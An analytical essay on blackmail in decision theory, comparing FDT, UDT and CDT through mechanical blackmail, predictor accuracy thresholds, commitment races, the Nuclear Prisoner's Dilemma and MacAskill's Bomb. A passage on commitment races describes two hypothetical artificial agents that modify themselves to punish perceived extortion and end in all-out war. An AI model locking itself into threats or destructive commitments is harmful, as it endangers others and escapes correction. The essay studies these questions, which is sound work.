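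Demski still considered the lack of a general account a grave difficulty, and thought it would be damning if some other theory could avoid it. At first he argued that none could, because physics is mathematics and CDT's suppositions must therefore be mathematical too. He withdrew the argument after a commenter answered that one can ask what would happen if a physical system were suddenly in a different state, and get a well-defined answer.

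Topper makes a related argument. Like Soares, Topper starts from the point that a deterministic agent could never have taken the options it rejects, so every theory has to reason about impossibilities. That is true, but it doesn't put the theories on an equal footing, because Carl can imagine his hand doing something else without imagining any change in mathematics.

The causal graphs of MacDermott and colleagues already offer one way to argue for refusing without supposing anything impossible. Schwarz himself suggests another, which is to replace the false supposition with "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem", which is an ordinary claim because there could be such agents. (He thinks the advice would still be wrong for a target who already has the letter.)

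Demski prefers to represent such problems as games with a single player. In mechanical blackmail, the target chooses at two points, once inside the threatener's simulation and once in reality. He can't tell them apart, so the rules of the game require the same answer at both. If he answers "refuse" in the simulation, the game ends without a threat. Whoever draws up the game must still decide that both choices belong to one player, which again raises the question of when two algorithms are the same. If the threatener runs the target's code, they fairly clearly are. The dentist makes no choice at the first point, because the blackmailer only looked up his profession.

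### What to infer from a letter that should not exist

Suppose a target intends to refuse and believes that his threatener predicts perfectly and writes only to people who will pay. If he then receives a letter, something has happened that his own beliefs rule out.

Critics say the target's decision problem starts with the letter, so the target can't choose a world in which it never came. Defenders reply that this confuses the order of events with the order of explanation. The letter came before the decision, but the threatener sent it because of what the target was going to do. Another response is that if the predictor is perfect, the target has no real choice and can only discover what kind of agent they are.

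One of his beliefs must be false. He may be someone who pays after all, or the threatener may have made a mistake or written to everyone. He may even be a simulation in the threatener's computer, in which case nobody has sent a real letter yet.

Some defenders of FDT conclude that the dependence never existed. If the target would always refuse when refusing prevents threats, a letter shows that refusing did not prevent this one. But the letter alone is not enough reason for him to pay as the dentist does. If he treated every letter as a reason to pay, a perfect predictor would foresee this and write to him. He needs other evidence that the threat did not depend on his decision, such as news that ten thousand strangers have received the same letter, and it must be evidence that a threatener who does predict him couldn't have faked.

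Suppose that before any letter comes, the target is 99.99% sure that the threatener is a perfect predictor and thinks there is a 0.01% chance that she writes to everyone. If he is certain that he would refuse, receiving the letter should make him certain that she writes to everyone. Under FDT he still refuses, though a follower of CDT would find this perverse. The policy of refusing costs him $1,000,000 once in ten thousand cases, or $100 on average, while the policy of paying costs $1,000. The $100 average already includes the case he now knows he is in.

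Few people are so sure of themselves. A target might think, before any letter arrives, that there is a 5% chance he will give in. He is certain to get a letter if he is going to give in, and has a one in ten thousand chance of getting one if he isn't. When he opens a letter, he should therefore be about 99.8% confident that he will pay. The letter is mostly evidence about his own decision, which he has not made yet, so under FDT it gives him no reason to pay. If he refuses, he can be certain that the blackmailer was not a perfect predictor, but not before then.

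## How accurate the threatener must be

Under FDT, a target who thinks there is a 0.01% chance that his threatener writes to everyone should still refuse. At 0.1%, refusing would cost as much on average as paying, and above that he should pay. The third premise, that the threatener's expectation is accurate enough, therefore has a threshold that depends on the sums at stake.

Refusing is the better policy when the refuser's average loss, r × D, is below the payer's, q × c. In terms of the two threat rates, that means

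r / q < c / D

In mechanical blackmail, c/D is $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.1%. Refusers must receive fewer than one threat for every thousand that payers receive.

Yudkowsky and Soares try two error rates. In the first, the blackmailer wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay, and so sends a letter, 0.09% of the time. Refusing then costs $900 on average, while paying costs a certain $1,000, so Fiona refuses. They then write that Fiona pays if the chance of error is 0.011%. That must be a slip, because at 0.011% refusing costs only $110. They presumably meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100. With that correction, Fiona pays a blackmailer who is right 99.89% of the time, even in FDT's founding paper.

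### Why blackmail needs a better predictor than Newcomb's problem

FDT usually requires much less accuracy from a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein call it a common misconception that these problems arise only when someone predicts perfectly. They give the example of an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can tell 90% of the time whether it will cooperate. In Newcomb's problem with the usual sums, an FDT agent takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Topper's driver in the desert misjudges three passengers in ten, but with a fare of $1,000 and a life worth $1,000,000, paying is the better policy once she is right more than 50.03% of the time.

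A blackmailer with the same kind of error and accuracy a threatens a payer with probability a and a refuser with probability 1 − a. Refusing is better when a is greater than D/(D + c), which is 99.9% for mechanical blackmail. If she were right 90% of the time, a refuser would lose $100,000 on average and a payer would lose $900.

The two cases differ in who risks the large loss. In the desert, passengers who would pay and passengers who wouldn't both risk being left to die, and the better policy is the one with the smaller risk. In mechanical blackmail, only a refuser risks losing the $1,000,000, and he can gain only $1,000 by refusing.

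When the demand is nearly as large as the threatened harm, refusing is better even if the threatener is a mediocre predictor. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher demands $100 million and threatens a loss of $150 million, so the agent should refuse if the researcher predicts its response correctly more than 60% of the time. At 90% accuracy, an agent that refuses loses $15 million on average, while one that pays loses $90 million.

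### A blackmailer's success rate

A threatener can collect from nearly everyone without predicting accurately. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn discusses a case from omnizoid, a blogger who thinks FDT is crazy. A blackmailer demands $1 to keep a victim's worst secrets, and the chance that he picks someone who would refuse is one in a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Heighn takes this as the error rate of a blackmailer who runs the target's decision procedure, and values the secrets at $1,000,000. Refusing then costs almost nothing on average, so it beats paying $1. But Heighn notes that the description also fits a blackmailer who writes to everyone in a world where one person in a googol refuses, and FDT pays that blackmailer.

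On both readings, nearly everyone who gets a letter pays. The readings differ in how many refusers get letters, and the target needs to know only that.

Refusers may also be too rare to deter a threatener. In a discussion under the online post *Blackmail, continued*, one commenter thought that ten UDT agents among a thousand CDT agents would still be vulnerable. Suppose, for illustration, that a blackmailer demands $1,000 from each agent and that carrying out the harm costs her $50,000 each time. If she writes to all 1,010, the CDT agents pay her $1,000,000, and she spends $500,000 harming the ten UDT agents who refuse. She makes a profit without predicting who will refuse, and 99% of her letters succeed even though every refuser gets one.

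If each executed threat costs her $1,000,000, as in mechanical blackmail, she would lose money by writing to everyone, so she has to screen people. She still breaks even if she wrongly writes to one of the ten refusers. That makes r 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% below which refusing is the better policy for the target. Her own break-even point would fall to 0.1% only if refusers were as common as payers. A threatener's fear of loss therefore protects refusers well only where they are common.

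Another commenter answered that the UDT agents would be safe in any proportion if they could credibly identify themselves. Someone replied that the blackmailer would also have to convince the CDT agents that she could tell the two types apart. Otherwise the CDT agents might see her spare the UDT agents and expect to be spared too if they refused.

### Adding threateners who ignore predictions

Yudkowsky and Soares consider one blackmailer with one error rate. Their calculation extends easily to a mixture. Let u be the share of unconditional threateners, and let e be the rate at which the others wrongly threaten a refuser. If every payer receives a threat, q is 1 and

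r = u + (1 − u) × e

If e is 0.0009, as in Fiona's first calculation, and u is 0.0002, r is about 0.0011. Refusing mechanical blackmail then costs about $1,100 on average, so Fiona pays. Any share of unconditional threateners above about one in ten thousand is enough to change her answer.

The same rates give very different results for other sums. The last case in this table combines Heighn's value for the harm with the $1 demand from Schwarz's objection to FDT.

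| Demand and harm | Refuse if r/q is below | Payer's average loss | Refuser's average loss, u = 0 | Refuser's average loss, u = 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 against $1,000,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 | $900 (refuse) | $1,100 (pay) |
| $100 million against $150 million | 66.7% | $100 million | $135,000 (refuse) | $165,000 (refuse) |
| $1 against ruin worth $1,000,000 | 0.0001% | $1 | $900 (pay) | $1,100 (pay) |

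So the larger the demand, the less accurate the threatener has to be for FDT to recommend refusing. Most people would probably guess the opposite, since giving in to a small demand feels like less of a surrender.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an essay that tries to rebuild FDT without impossible suppositions, uses a similar weighting. The agent starts from the act that CDT recommends and departs from it only if she finds a likely correspondence between her own decision process and something else in the world, such as a threatener's simulation of her. She then weights the benefit by the probability that the correspondence is real. With the remaining probability, nothing in the world responds to her policy. In mechanical blackmail, that remaining probability corresponds to u. Even if any simulation of her would be flawless, she should refuse only if she is more than 99.9%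 sure that one exists.

A target would find it hard to become that sure. The essay recommends checking a supposed predictor's record and using randomised trials to rule out a superficial correlation, but few targets can run trials on their blackmailer. Counting past cases is hardly easier. Suppose someone looks for refusers whom blackmailers had considered targeting and finds that none received a letter. He would need about 3,000 such people to be 95% confident that r is below 0.1%, and about three million to be sure enough for the $1 demand.

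### What a fallible threatener can charge

When q is 1, a threatener can get any sum below r × D from a target who follows FDT and knows r. The blackmailer with the 0.09% error rate gets nothing if she asks Fiona for $1,000, but Fiona pays if the demand is $899, because refusing would cost her $900 on average.

The worse the threatener is at predicting, the more she can demand from Fiona. At an error rate of 5%, she can ask for nearly $50,000, while a perfect predictor can't get anything. She also loses something whenever she mistakenly threatens a real refuser, so she still has reason to be careful in a town full of them. But where most people would pay, a reputation for bad judgment helps her, and she gains most by not judging at all. This gives some threateners a motive to make threats regardless of whether they expect the victim to pay.

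Schwarz describes his blackmailer as "extremely reliable" but not infallible. For FDT to recommend refusing her $1 demand, the target must think that she wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Many reliable blackmailers would make mistakes more often than that, and FDT would then recommend paying, as Schwarz does. If paying would bring further demands, their cost counts toward c. At an error rate of 0.09%, FDT recommends refusing only if paying the dollar would cost the target more than $900 in the end.

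Mechanical blackmail also rules out bluffing. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, analyses a game in which the threatener can bluff. The victim resists or complies, and the threatener accepts or punishes. He observes that a threat is usually implausible because it would be costly to carry out. The break-even condition can take account of this. If b is the probability that harm follows a refusal, refusing is better when

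(r / q) × b < c / D

If the mixture that made Fiona pay also includes a one-in-ten chance of a bluff, the average cost of refusing falls to about $990, and she refuses again. Carl uses the same formula but fixes r/q at 1, because he takes it as given that he has received the threat. He refuses to pay $1,000 only if he thinks fewer than one in a thousand such threats are carried out.

### Average losses and executed threats

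Two policies can have similar average losses but spread them very differently. Suppose a million payers and a million refusers each face the blackmailer with the 0.09% error rate. The payers hand over $1 billion in total, and she carries out no threats. Nine hundred refusers get letters, and the program carries out the threat against each of them. The refusers lose $900 million in total, $100 less per person than the payers, but the whole loss falls on those nine hundred people, each of whom could have avoided it by paying $1,000.

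The average also leaves out the threatener's losses. Each publication costs her $1,000,000 too, so the nine hundred executed threats destroy $1.8 billion, while the payers' $1 billion is only transferred to her. Someone who cared equally about everyone's money, including hers, would prefer the payers' outcome in this example. They might not in the long run, since the payments make it profitable to keep blackmailing.

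Fiona's calculation treats losing $1,000,000 as a thousand times as bad as losing $1,000. For most people it is worse. Economists often use logarithmic utility, under which losing a given fraction of one's wealth is equally bad at any level of wealth. For a target with $1,100,000 and logarithmic utility, losing $1,000,000 is about 2,600 times as bad as losing $1,000. The break-even point therefore drops to 0.038%, and he pays the blackmailer whom Fiona refuses.

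When the harm is death, the ratio can become extreme. In MacAskill's puzzle Bomb, an agent can pay $100 for a safe box or take another box for free. A predictor put a deadly bomb in the free box if she predicted that he would pay, and she left a note saying the bomb is there. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. Heighn recommends taking the free box unless the agent values his life at more than $100 trillion trillion, which is c divided by r. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* recasts the puzzle as ransomware. An extortionist encrypts a company's data only if she predicts that it will pay $100 to recover it, because she also loses if she attacks and it refuses. In the rare case where she is wrong, the company refuses and loses its data. The essay describes this loss as the downside of a policy that succeeds in every other case.

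That price depends on taking the stated error rate literally. One of Heighn's readers remarked that, at such a low rate, the note is much more likely to be false than the predictor is to have erred. The chance of a false note favors the free box, but other doubts favor the safe one. For example, if one predictor in a hundred thousand planted the bomb regardless of what she foresaw, an agent who values his life at more than $10 million should pay the $100.

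Often the harm would fall on someone other than the person who decides. Suppose that publishing the secret would also cost the target's business partner $1,000,000. If the target counts her loss as his own, refusing the blackmailer with the 0.09% error rate costs $1,800 on average, which is more than the $1,000 demanded, so he should pay. If he ignores her loss, he refuses, which saves him $100 on average but costs her $900 on average. Governments dealing with hostage-takers are in this position, because the lives at risk are other people's. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not to Bargain*, ask when a government would want to bind itself never to negotiate with terrorists, and how much it should spend on making terrorist operations fail.

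A private target may find it easier to reduce the harm than to find out how well threateners predict. A company with good backups might lose $50,000 to ransomware instead of $1,000,000. With a $1,000 demand, the break-even point then rises from 0.1% to 2%, and if the company refused, it would lose only $55 on average against the mixture of threateners that made Fiona pay.

### Where the rates come from

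The mechanical blackmail problem specifies r and q, but an actual target has to estimate them. In UDT they come from a prior, which assigns probabilities to every kind of threatener the agent might meet, so the policy of refusing can only be as good as that prior.

A target who is unsure how well blackmailers predict should use the average value of r, because a refuser's expected loss is proportional to it. If he is 99% sure that they predict perfectly and thinks there is a 1% chance that they write to everyone, his average r is 1%. Refusing then costs him $10,000 in expectation, so he should pay the $1,000 even though he thinks the blackmailer is very probably a good predictor.

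Underestimating r can cost the target more than overestimating it. If he puts r at 1% when it is really 0.05%, he pays $1,000 to avoid an average loss of $500. If he makes the opposite mistake, he refuses and loses an average of $10,000 instead of paying $1,000. The expected loss from refusing already accounts for his uncertainty about r, so adding a safety margin in favor of paying would count that uncertainty twice.

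A target can avoid some of these mistakes with a policy that prescribes one response to a mass mailing and another to a letter from someone who has studied him. The break-even condition then applies separately to each kind of letter. He might refuse the careful threatener and pay the mass mailer. But if careful threateners know this and can easily disguise their letters as mass mailings, they will all do so, and he will face the original mixture again.

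Ellsberg lists other ways a blackmailer can influence a victim's estimates, including making the victim unsure what would be rational and appearing irrational himself. He concludes that successful blackmail is an art because estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective. A display of madness is meant to raise the target's estimate of u, and in mechanical blackmail a rise of a few hundredths of a percentage point can be enough. An updateless target would respond to the display only if sane threateners found it hard to imitate.

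*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* grants that updatelessness is exactly what someone needs if they have a prior and only want the best average result according to it. But it argues that updateless agents probably do worse on average in complex environments, where a prior made in advance will leave out a lot. A target whose prior gave no weight to unconditional threateners would keep refusing them however many he met. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, objects more generally that an updateless policy is best only from the standpoint of the prior, and an agent who has seen more no longer has that standpoint.

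Two parties with different priors can also harm each other by each following the policy that looks best to them. A threatener may believe that nearly everyone who claims to refuse will pay, so she writes to all of them. Her target may believe that nearly all threateners foresee refusals, so he refuses. The program then publishes the secret, and each of them loses $1,000,000.

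## Threateners who commit themselves first

A threatener might write to everyone because she misjudges her targets, but she could also do it on purpose. The fourth premise of the argument for refusing is that the threatener has not committed herself first. Mechanical blackmail meets this condition, since she decides whether to start the program only after predicting what the target will do. But suppose she reasons as Fiona does and asks which policy would serve her best, given how targets respond to it. She may conclude that she should threaten people whatever she expects them to do, and make sure they know it.

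### Two stubborn policies

Suppose the threatener predicts perfectly and chooses between two policies. This table lists the target's result first. The target loses c if he pays and D if the threatener carries out the threat, and she loses k by carrying it out.

| Threatener's policy | Target pays if threatened | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten only people who would pay | −c, +c | 0, 0 |
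| Threaten everyone | −c, +c | −D, −k |

The table has two Nash equilibria. In one, she threatens only payers and he refuses, so she makes no threat. In the other, she threatens everyone and he pays. An FDT agent who takes her policy as fixed refuses in the top row and pays in the bottom row, where whether she threatens him no longer depends on his decision.

Threatening everyone gains the threatener nothing against a target who has already settled his policy. If he pays, she would have received the same c by threatening only payers, and if he refuses, she loses k. She gains only from a target who looks at her policy before choosing his own. He would refuse if she threatened only payers, and he pays because she threatens refusers too. Similarly, his refusal helps him only against a threatener who looks at his policy before choosing hers.

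Parfit's island story already contains this problem. An enslaved man frees himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, which works because his enslaver foolishly never threatened to disregard such a change.

### At least as well as a rock

Yudkowsky thinks it makes sense for the target to be the stubborn one. *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”*, a question posted online, quotes his argument at length. He holds that a rational agent should always do at least as well for itself as a rock. Acting like a rock is simple and takes few resources, so an agent that is doing worse can just imitate one. He allows one exception, for an opponent who wants to punish a particular way of deciding and will accept a loss to do it.

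Yudkowsky's example adds a third option, Nuke, to the prisoner's dilemma. If either player presses it, both get −100. The players are programs that can read each other's code, or politicians with a record of doing what they say. Yudkowsky leaves the other payoffs open, so the ones used here come from Soares and Fallenstein's version. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. One player announces that she will defect if the other cooperates and press Nuke otherwise. A naive opponent compares 0 with −100 and cooperates, so the threatener gets 3.

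She would have no reason to try this on a rock that always defects, because the rock would go on defecting and she would have blown herself up for nothing. She adopts the strategy only because she expects her opponent to respond by cooperating, so he is better off unable to respond that way. Yudkowsky still wants him to be able to respond to offers, since two players who know each other's code can move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, which a rock can't do.

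The poster imagines a threatener who nukes even rocks, because her other victims might turn themselves into rocks if they saw that rocks came to no harm. She is willing to nuke an occasional rock to keep the others surrendering. This changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other, the one who swerves loses, and both die if neither does. The threatener is herself a rock that never swerves, and the poster asks whether followers of FDT and its relatives would really rather be nuked than give way.

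With the payoffs above, nuking a defecting rock leaves her 101 worse off than defecting, which would have given her 1. Each victim who surrenders gives her 2 more than mutual defection would, so she needs at least 51 surrenders for every rock she nukes, or 102 if her victims would otherwise have cooperated with her on equal terms. Yudkowsky's exception therefore covers more than it seems to, because she can profit from nuking rocks without any grudge against them, as long as enough potential victims respond by surrendering. If most potential victims followed his advice, too few would surrender and the threats would stop. But a lone rock among a hundred people who surrender may still be nuked and get −100.

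### The rock with "$9" painted on it

The case that most troubles defenders of adaptable agents is a rock with "$9" painted on it. The rock and an agent have $10 to divide, and neither gets anything if their claims total more than $10. An adaptable agent claims $1, because the alternative is nothing, and the rock "gets" $9. The agent has done as well as it could against this rock, since a second rock with "$5" painted on it would have got nothing in the agent's place. But whoever painted the first rock has done nine times better than the agent.

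Stubborn players can also do better than policy-level reasoners when nobody is making threats. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, lists as an unsolved puzzle a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents, who are randomly paired for a single prisoner's dilemma without knowing who follows which theory. Suppose nine in ten follow UDT. The UDT agents cooperate, because their choices are correlated, and average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, as would a rock that always defected. A UDT agent can't gain by imitating the rock, because the other UDT agents would do the same and they would all average about 1. UDT agents therefore fail a test that requires them to do as well as a rock in the same population.

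### A race to commit

If being the stubborn party is an advantage, each side has a reason to become stubborn before the other does. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) uses "consequentialists" to mean agents who look only at the expected consequences of their options and ignore how those options came about. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is worth more to them. When they play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Reputation usually keeps this in check, since even such a coward won't hand over his lunch money if he thinks it will bring him many more bullies.

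Which agent commits first depends on the order in which agents discover each other's commitments, not on clock time. Agents can discover these commitments by reasoning as well as by observation, and each gives way to those it has discovered so far. An agent who works out that its opponent will never yield has therefore come second, even if the opponent has not yet acted. Decision theorists call this ordering logical time. It puts pressure on agents to commit before they have thought much, because each does better individually by committing early, even though they would do better collectively if they all learnt more first.

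Two agents that commit without knowing about each other can lock in a disaster, even if neither meant to exploit anyone. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that each modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts as bullying any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. If two parties divide $10 and the first has no use for more than $5, the Nash solution gives them $5 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first $3.33 and the second $6.67. Each agent can sincerely hold the standard that favors it and see the other's claim as extortion. In Kokotajlo's story, the two agents meet many years later and end up in all-out war. The state and its neighbor are also each sure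 that the other is the one making threats, but they can still back down.

Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is a big one, though in a note added in 2020 he called it one of the most important things to think about. When he first learnt about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

### Two updateless agents

UDT seems to avoid the race to commit first, because an agent that can always do what it would have wanted to commit to doing doesn't need to hurry to commit.

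DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts that updatelessness might save an agent from foolish commitments, such as one made only because it hadn't thought of an obvious compromise. Even then, the agent must convince others that it really is updateless. The harder problem is that both parties can be updateless. If their priors clash, the threatener may commit to threatening everyone and the target to refusing everyone. Neither lets its choice depend on the other's, so in DiGiovanni's phrase they are "back to playing a game of simultaneous Chicken". The more each expects the other to swerve, the more reason it has to drive on, and their priors may not agree about who will swerve.

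The symmetry objection is that the threatener can also use the reasoning behind "be someone who refuses". UDT gives each party the policy that is best by its own prior, but it doesn't make the two policies compatible. The objection doesn't show that the target should pay.

Dai, who devised UDT, now has similar doubts. He writes that the race extends into logical time. The most obvious remedy is to be updateless about logical facts as well as observations, but he says it isn't clear how to make that work. He is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track, and he thinks MIRI should have presented FDT as evidence that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised, not as a clear advance. A later post has a bolder title, *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct*. A commenter replied that FDT handles many of the usual cases well but has known defects,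 and that the broader family of logical decision theories is a safer bet.

### Refusing whoever painted the rock

FDT recommends that a driver swerve to avoid a rolling boulder, because whether boulders roll doesn't depend on how drivers respond. A target might therefore apply the incentive test, refuse only threats aimed at people who pay, and give in to the rest. This spares him harm that refusing wouldn't deter, but it rewards threateners who can make their threats seem equally independent of his response. A threatener might do this by sending a messenger who has no authority to bargain, or by destroying her own means of calling off the harm.

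In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) argued that threateners who commit first pose little danger. Nobody has to look at another party's commitment before making their own, and a commitment can't influence someone who hasn't looked at it. Anyone thinking of committing first should therefore expect to meet others who have committed just as blindly, and should choose a demand compatible with theirs.

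A commenter on that post defended refusal differently, arguing that turning down the rock's $1 punishes the earlier decision to make an unfair demand, even though the rock can no longer decide anything. Hiding the rock's origins wouldn't work for long, because if most of the rocks that turned up had once been greedy negotiators, people would learn to suspect every rock.

How suspicious a target has to be depends on the amounts at stake, by the same break-even rule that applies to fallible blackmailers. Compared with an even split, a target who gives in to the $9 rock loses $4 and one who refuses loses $5. Refusing is therefore the better policy unless more than 80% of the rocks he would meet as a yielder would have come anyway. In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, giving in leaves him 1 worse off than mutual defection and refusing leaves him 101 worse off, so he should refuse only if fewer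 than 1% of the threats would have come anyway. People often use the $9 rock as the standard example of the problem, but it is a fairly easy case for the refuser. Refusing is much harder to justify when a small demand is backed by enormous harm.

The 2025 post's writer then found what he called a potentially fatal flaw in his own argument. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to a rock with an ultimatum, provided that whoever became the rock did so without knowing about the exception. This would help the agent whenever it met such a rock, and it wouldn't attract more of them, since anyone who became a rock because of the exception wouldn't qualify for it. But if it makes sense for everyone to add the exception, becoming a rock is advantageous after all, as long as one does it without realising this. He had earlier put the chance that his solution worked at 75%, but three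 days later he wrote that commitment races might remain a serious problem.

The exception seems correct by FDT's standards. It covers threateners whose commitment didn't depend on how the target decides, and refusing can't deter them, just as the dentist's refusal can't deter a blackmailer who only looked up his profession. But the exception leaves unclear which commitments are independent. Someone who commits on a hunch that people generally back down hasn't studied this target, but her hunch may still reflect how people like him reason. The writer later allowed that a simple mind might be influenced in this way, because a more complex mind may decide using simpler algorithms that the simple one can imagine.

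### What the threatener has to believe

A common reply to the symmetry objection is that an unconditional threat is worth adopting only if some targets pay. This is true, but a threatener who predicts well can already collect from people who pay everyone. Threatening everybody brings her extra money only from targets who adapt, that is, those who refuse a choosy threatener and pay a committed one. If adapters make up a share b of the targets she meets and steadfast refusers a share s, committing herself gains her b × c and costs her s × k. It is profitable only when

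b / s > k / c

In mechanical blackmail, publishing the secret costs the blackmailer $1,000,000 and a payment earns her $1,000. To profit, she needs more than a thousand adapters for every steadfast refuser, so a few steadfast refusers protect everyone. If publishing cost her only $50, she would profit with more than one adapter for every twenty steadfast refusers.

The Fiona of the first table, who pays once the threatener's conduct no longer depends on her decision, is an adapter, and committed threateners profit from people like her. She can avoid this by asking whether the threatener's earlier choice to commit depended on her decision. If the threatener committed herself because she expected targets to give in to committed threateners, that choice depended on what Fiona's decision function returns when Fiona faces a committed threatener. The argument for refusing threats then applies to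 the commitment too, and Fiona should refuse if the forecast was accurate enough.

Its premises also carry over, however, including the fourth, that the threatener must not have decided to commit herself before considering how targets would respond. She is also deterred by her beliefs about b and s, not by their true values. If she starts from a prior on which nearly everybody adapts, she commits herself, and a steadfast refuser finds out too late that she was wrong. So the reply that unconditional threats don't benefit the threatener needs the further assumption that her prior gives enough weight to steadfast refusers. The reply that targets should ignore commitments made to exploit them needs the same assumption, because ignoring such a commitment deters only a threatener who expected it. A target who refuses only threats aimed at payers chooses well whatever her prior, but he needs to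 know how she came to commit herself.

One could try to derive the missing assumption from the idea that capable agents will all reason alike. DiGiovanni examines this for a policy of demanding a fair share and rejecting unfair offers in proportion to their unfairness. The policy would work if nearly all agents used the same decision procedure and therefore adopted it. But agents may have to bargain long before they are capable enough to reason alike. Two followers of the same decision theory can still model a situation differently or attend to different evidence about each other. The best way to bargain also depends on whom an agent expects to meet, so agents with different histories will have learnt to bargain differently. The policy would also work if the other party chose her best response to it. DiGiovanni asks why the target should be confident that she will, when he has declined to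 choose his own policy as a response to hers to avoid being exploited.

DiGiovanni still expects that aggressive commitments won't be the norm, since a wider range of agents will accept fair demands. Blackmail also seems to differ from Chicken in a way that favors refusers. In Chicken, a driver does better by driving on than by swerving whenever the other driver swerves. In the blackmail table, a threatener who threatens everyone gains no more from a payer than one who picks her targets. Unless threatening everyone changes what targets do, it only adds the risk of losing k. This favors refusing when threateners predict well and lose a lot by doing the harm, as in mechanical blackmail. The asymmetry disappears if a threatener predicts badly or loses almost nothing by doing the harm, since she may as well threaten everyone.

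### Making collisions cheaper

Two parties who both refuse to back down can always end up in conflict, so several proposals try to limit the damage. In one, the responder accepts an unfair split only some of the time, which means giving up absolute refusal.

The 2025 post has a different scheme for dividing a pie. Each side commits blindly to a share and destroys whatever the other takes beyond the remainder. It then destroys another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of its claim. If both claim 51%, each ends up with x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x), so x = 47 and only 6% of the pie is wasted. The waste grows quickly as the claims increase. If both claimed 60%, each would keep 20%, and if both claimed two-thirds, neither would keep anything.

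DiGiovanni also discusses a proposal of Yudkowsky's in which each party lists outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair, perhaps a payoff of 100 for each. Every later entry is worse for both and lowers the party's own payoff more than the other's, as in 98 and 99, then 96 and 98. Parties with moderately different ideas of fairness meet partway down their lists, and neither gains by starting from a greedier idea. A party may still decline to take part if it is confident that the other would otherwise back down and doesn't much mind a fight, because it may think that joining would only make the other bolder. The other could promise not to ask for more because the party joined, but such a promise is hard to verify, since it concerns what the other would have done if it had held different beliefs.

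Reducing the losses from a collision can also weaken deterrence, because the threatener's own loss, k, makes it unprofitable for her to commit to threatening everyone. If some procedure cut the cost of an executed threat in mechanical blackmail from $1,000,000 to $50,000 for each side, a steadfast refuser would lose far less when the threatener misjudged him. But she would then need only a little over fifty adapters for every such refuser, instead of a thousand, to profit from threatening everyone.

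## Why causal decision theory pays

Carl, who follows causal decision theory, pays even a threatener who meets the first four premises of the argument for refusing. He does so because he rejects the fifth premise, that the target should follow the best policy even after the threat has arrived. He accepts that she would have left a known refuser alone, but she has already written to him, and nothing he does now can change that. He will lose less by paying than by refusing, so a friend who knew all the facts and cared only about his welfare would tell him to pay.

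Philosophers have long held that people would sometimes be better off if they were irrational. Schwarz gives the example of Donald, whose indiscretion Stormy has discovered. If Donald refuses to pay hush money and exposes her as a blackmailer, both suffer. Paying is better for him, and Stormy blackmails him because she knows this. If she had known he was irrational enough to expose her, she would not have blackmailed him. Schwarz accepts that the irrational Donald is better off, but denies that this makes exposing her rational.

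### Ruin for the sake of a dollar

Schwarz sharpens the disagreement with a case in which a blackmailer demands only $1. A man has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public, and he can keep it secret by paying once. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably but not infallibly, so someone who follows FDT can still receive her letter. The man is also rationally certain that he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter future blackmailers.

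Suppose ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer wrongly threatens one refuser in ten million, which is accurate enough for FDT to recommend refusing. Among ten million refusers, one gets a letter and loses $1,000,000, and the rest lose nothing. Ten million payers would lose a dollar each, or $10 million in total. Schwarz's question is about the one refuser who gets the letter, who could avoid ruin by paying a dollar but should refuse according to FDT.

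Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse to pay. He also says this isn't much of an objection, since Yudkowsky and Soares think paying is irrational and neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

The LessWrong user dxu answered that Schwarz wrongly assumes the person reading the letter is real. A threatener who predicts her target has to consider what he would do if he received a letter, so the reader may exist only in her forecast, and his decision determines whether he does. On dxu's account, a reader who pays is almost certainly real. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He thought he saw what dxu meant, but found no argument that it matters to a rational choice.

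### A bomb in the left-hand box

In the Bomb case from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the agent faces death rather than ruin. He must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100, while the left-hand box is free but holds a bomb that will burn him slowly to death. The predictor, who is long dead and errs once in a trillion trillion times, planted the bomb because a simulation of the agent took the right-hand box. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never again face a choice that anyone has predicted. FDT recommends the left-hand box.

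Bomb has the same structure as mechanical blackmail after a threat made in error.

| | Mechanical blackmail | Bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Small, certain loss | wiring $1,000 | paying $100 for the right-hand box |
| Large harm | publication, which costs $1,000,000 | burning to death |
| When the predictor sets up the harm | when she expects him to pay | when she expects him to take the right-hand box |
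| When someone who would not accept the small loss faces the harm | only when she errs | only when she errs |

The main difference from blackmail is that nobody in Bomb wants the agent's money or can still be deterred. MacAskill has removed every ordinary causal reason for taking the left-hand box.

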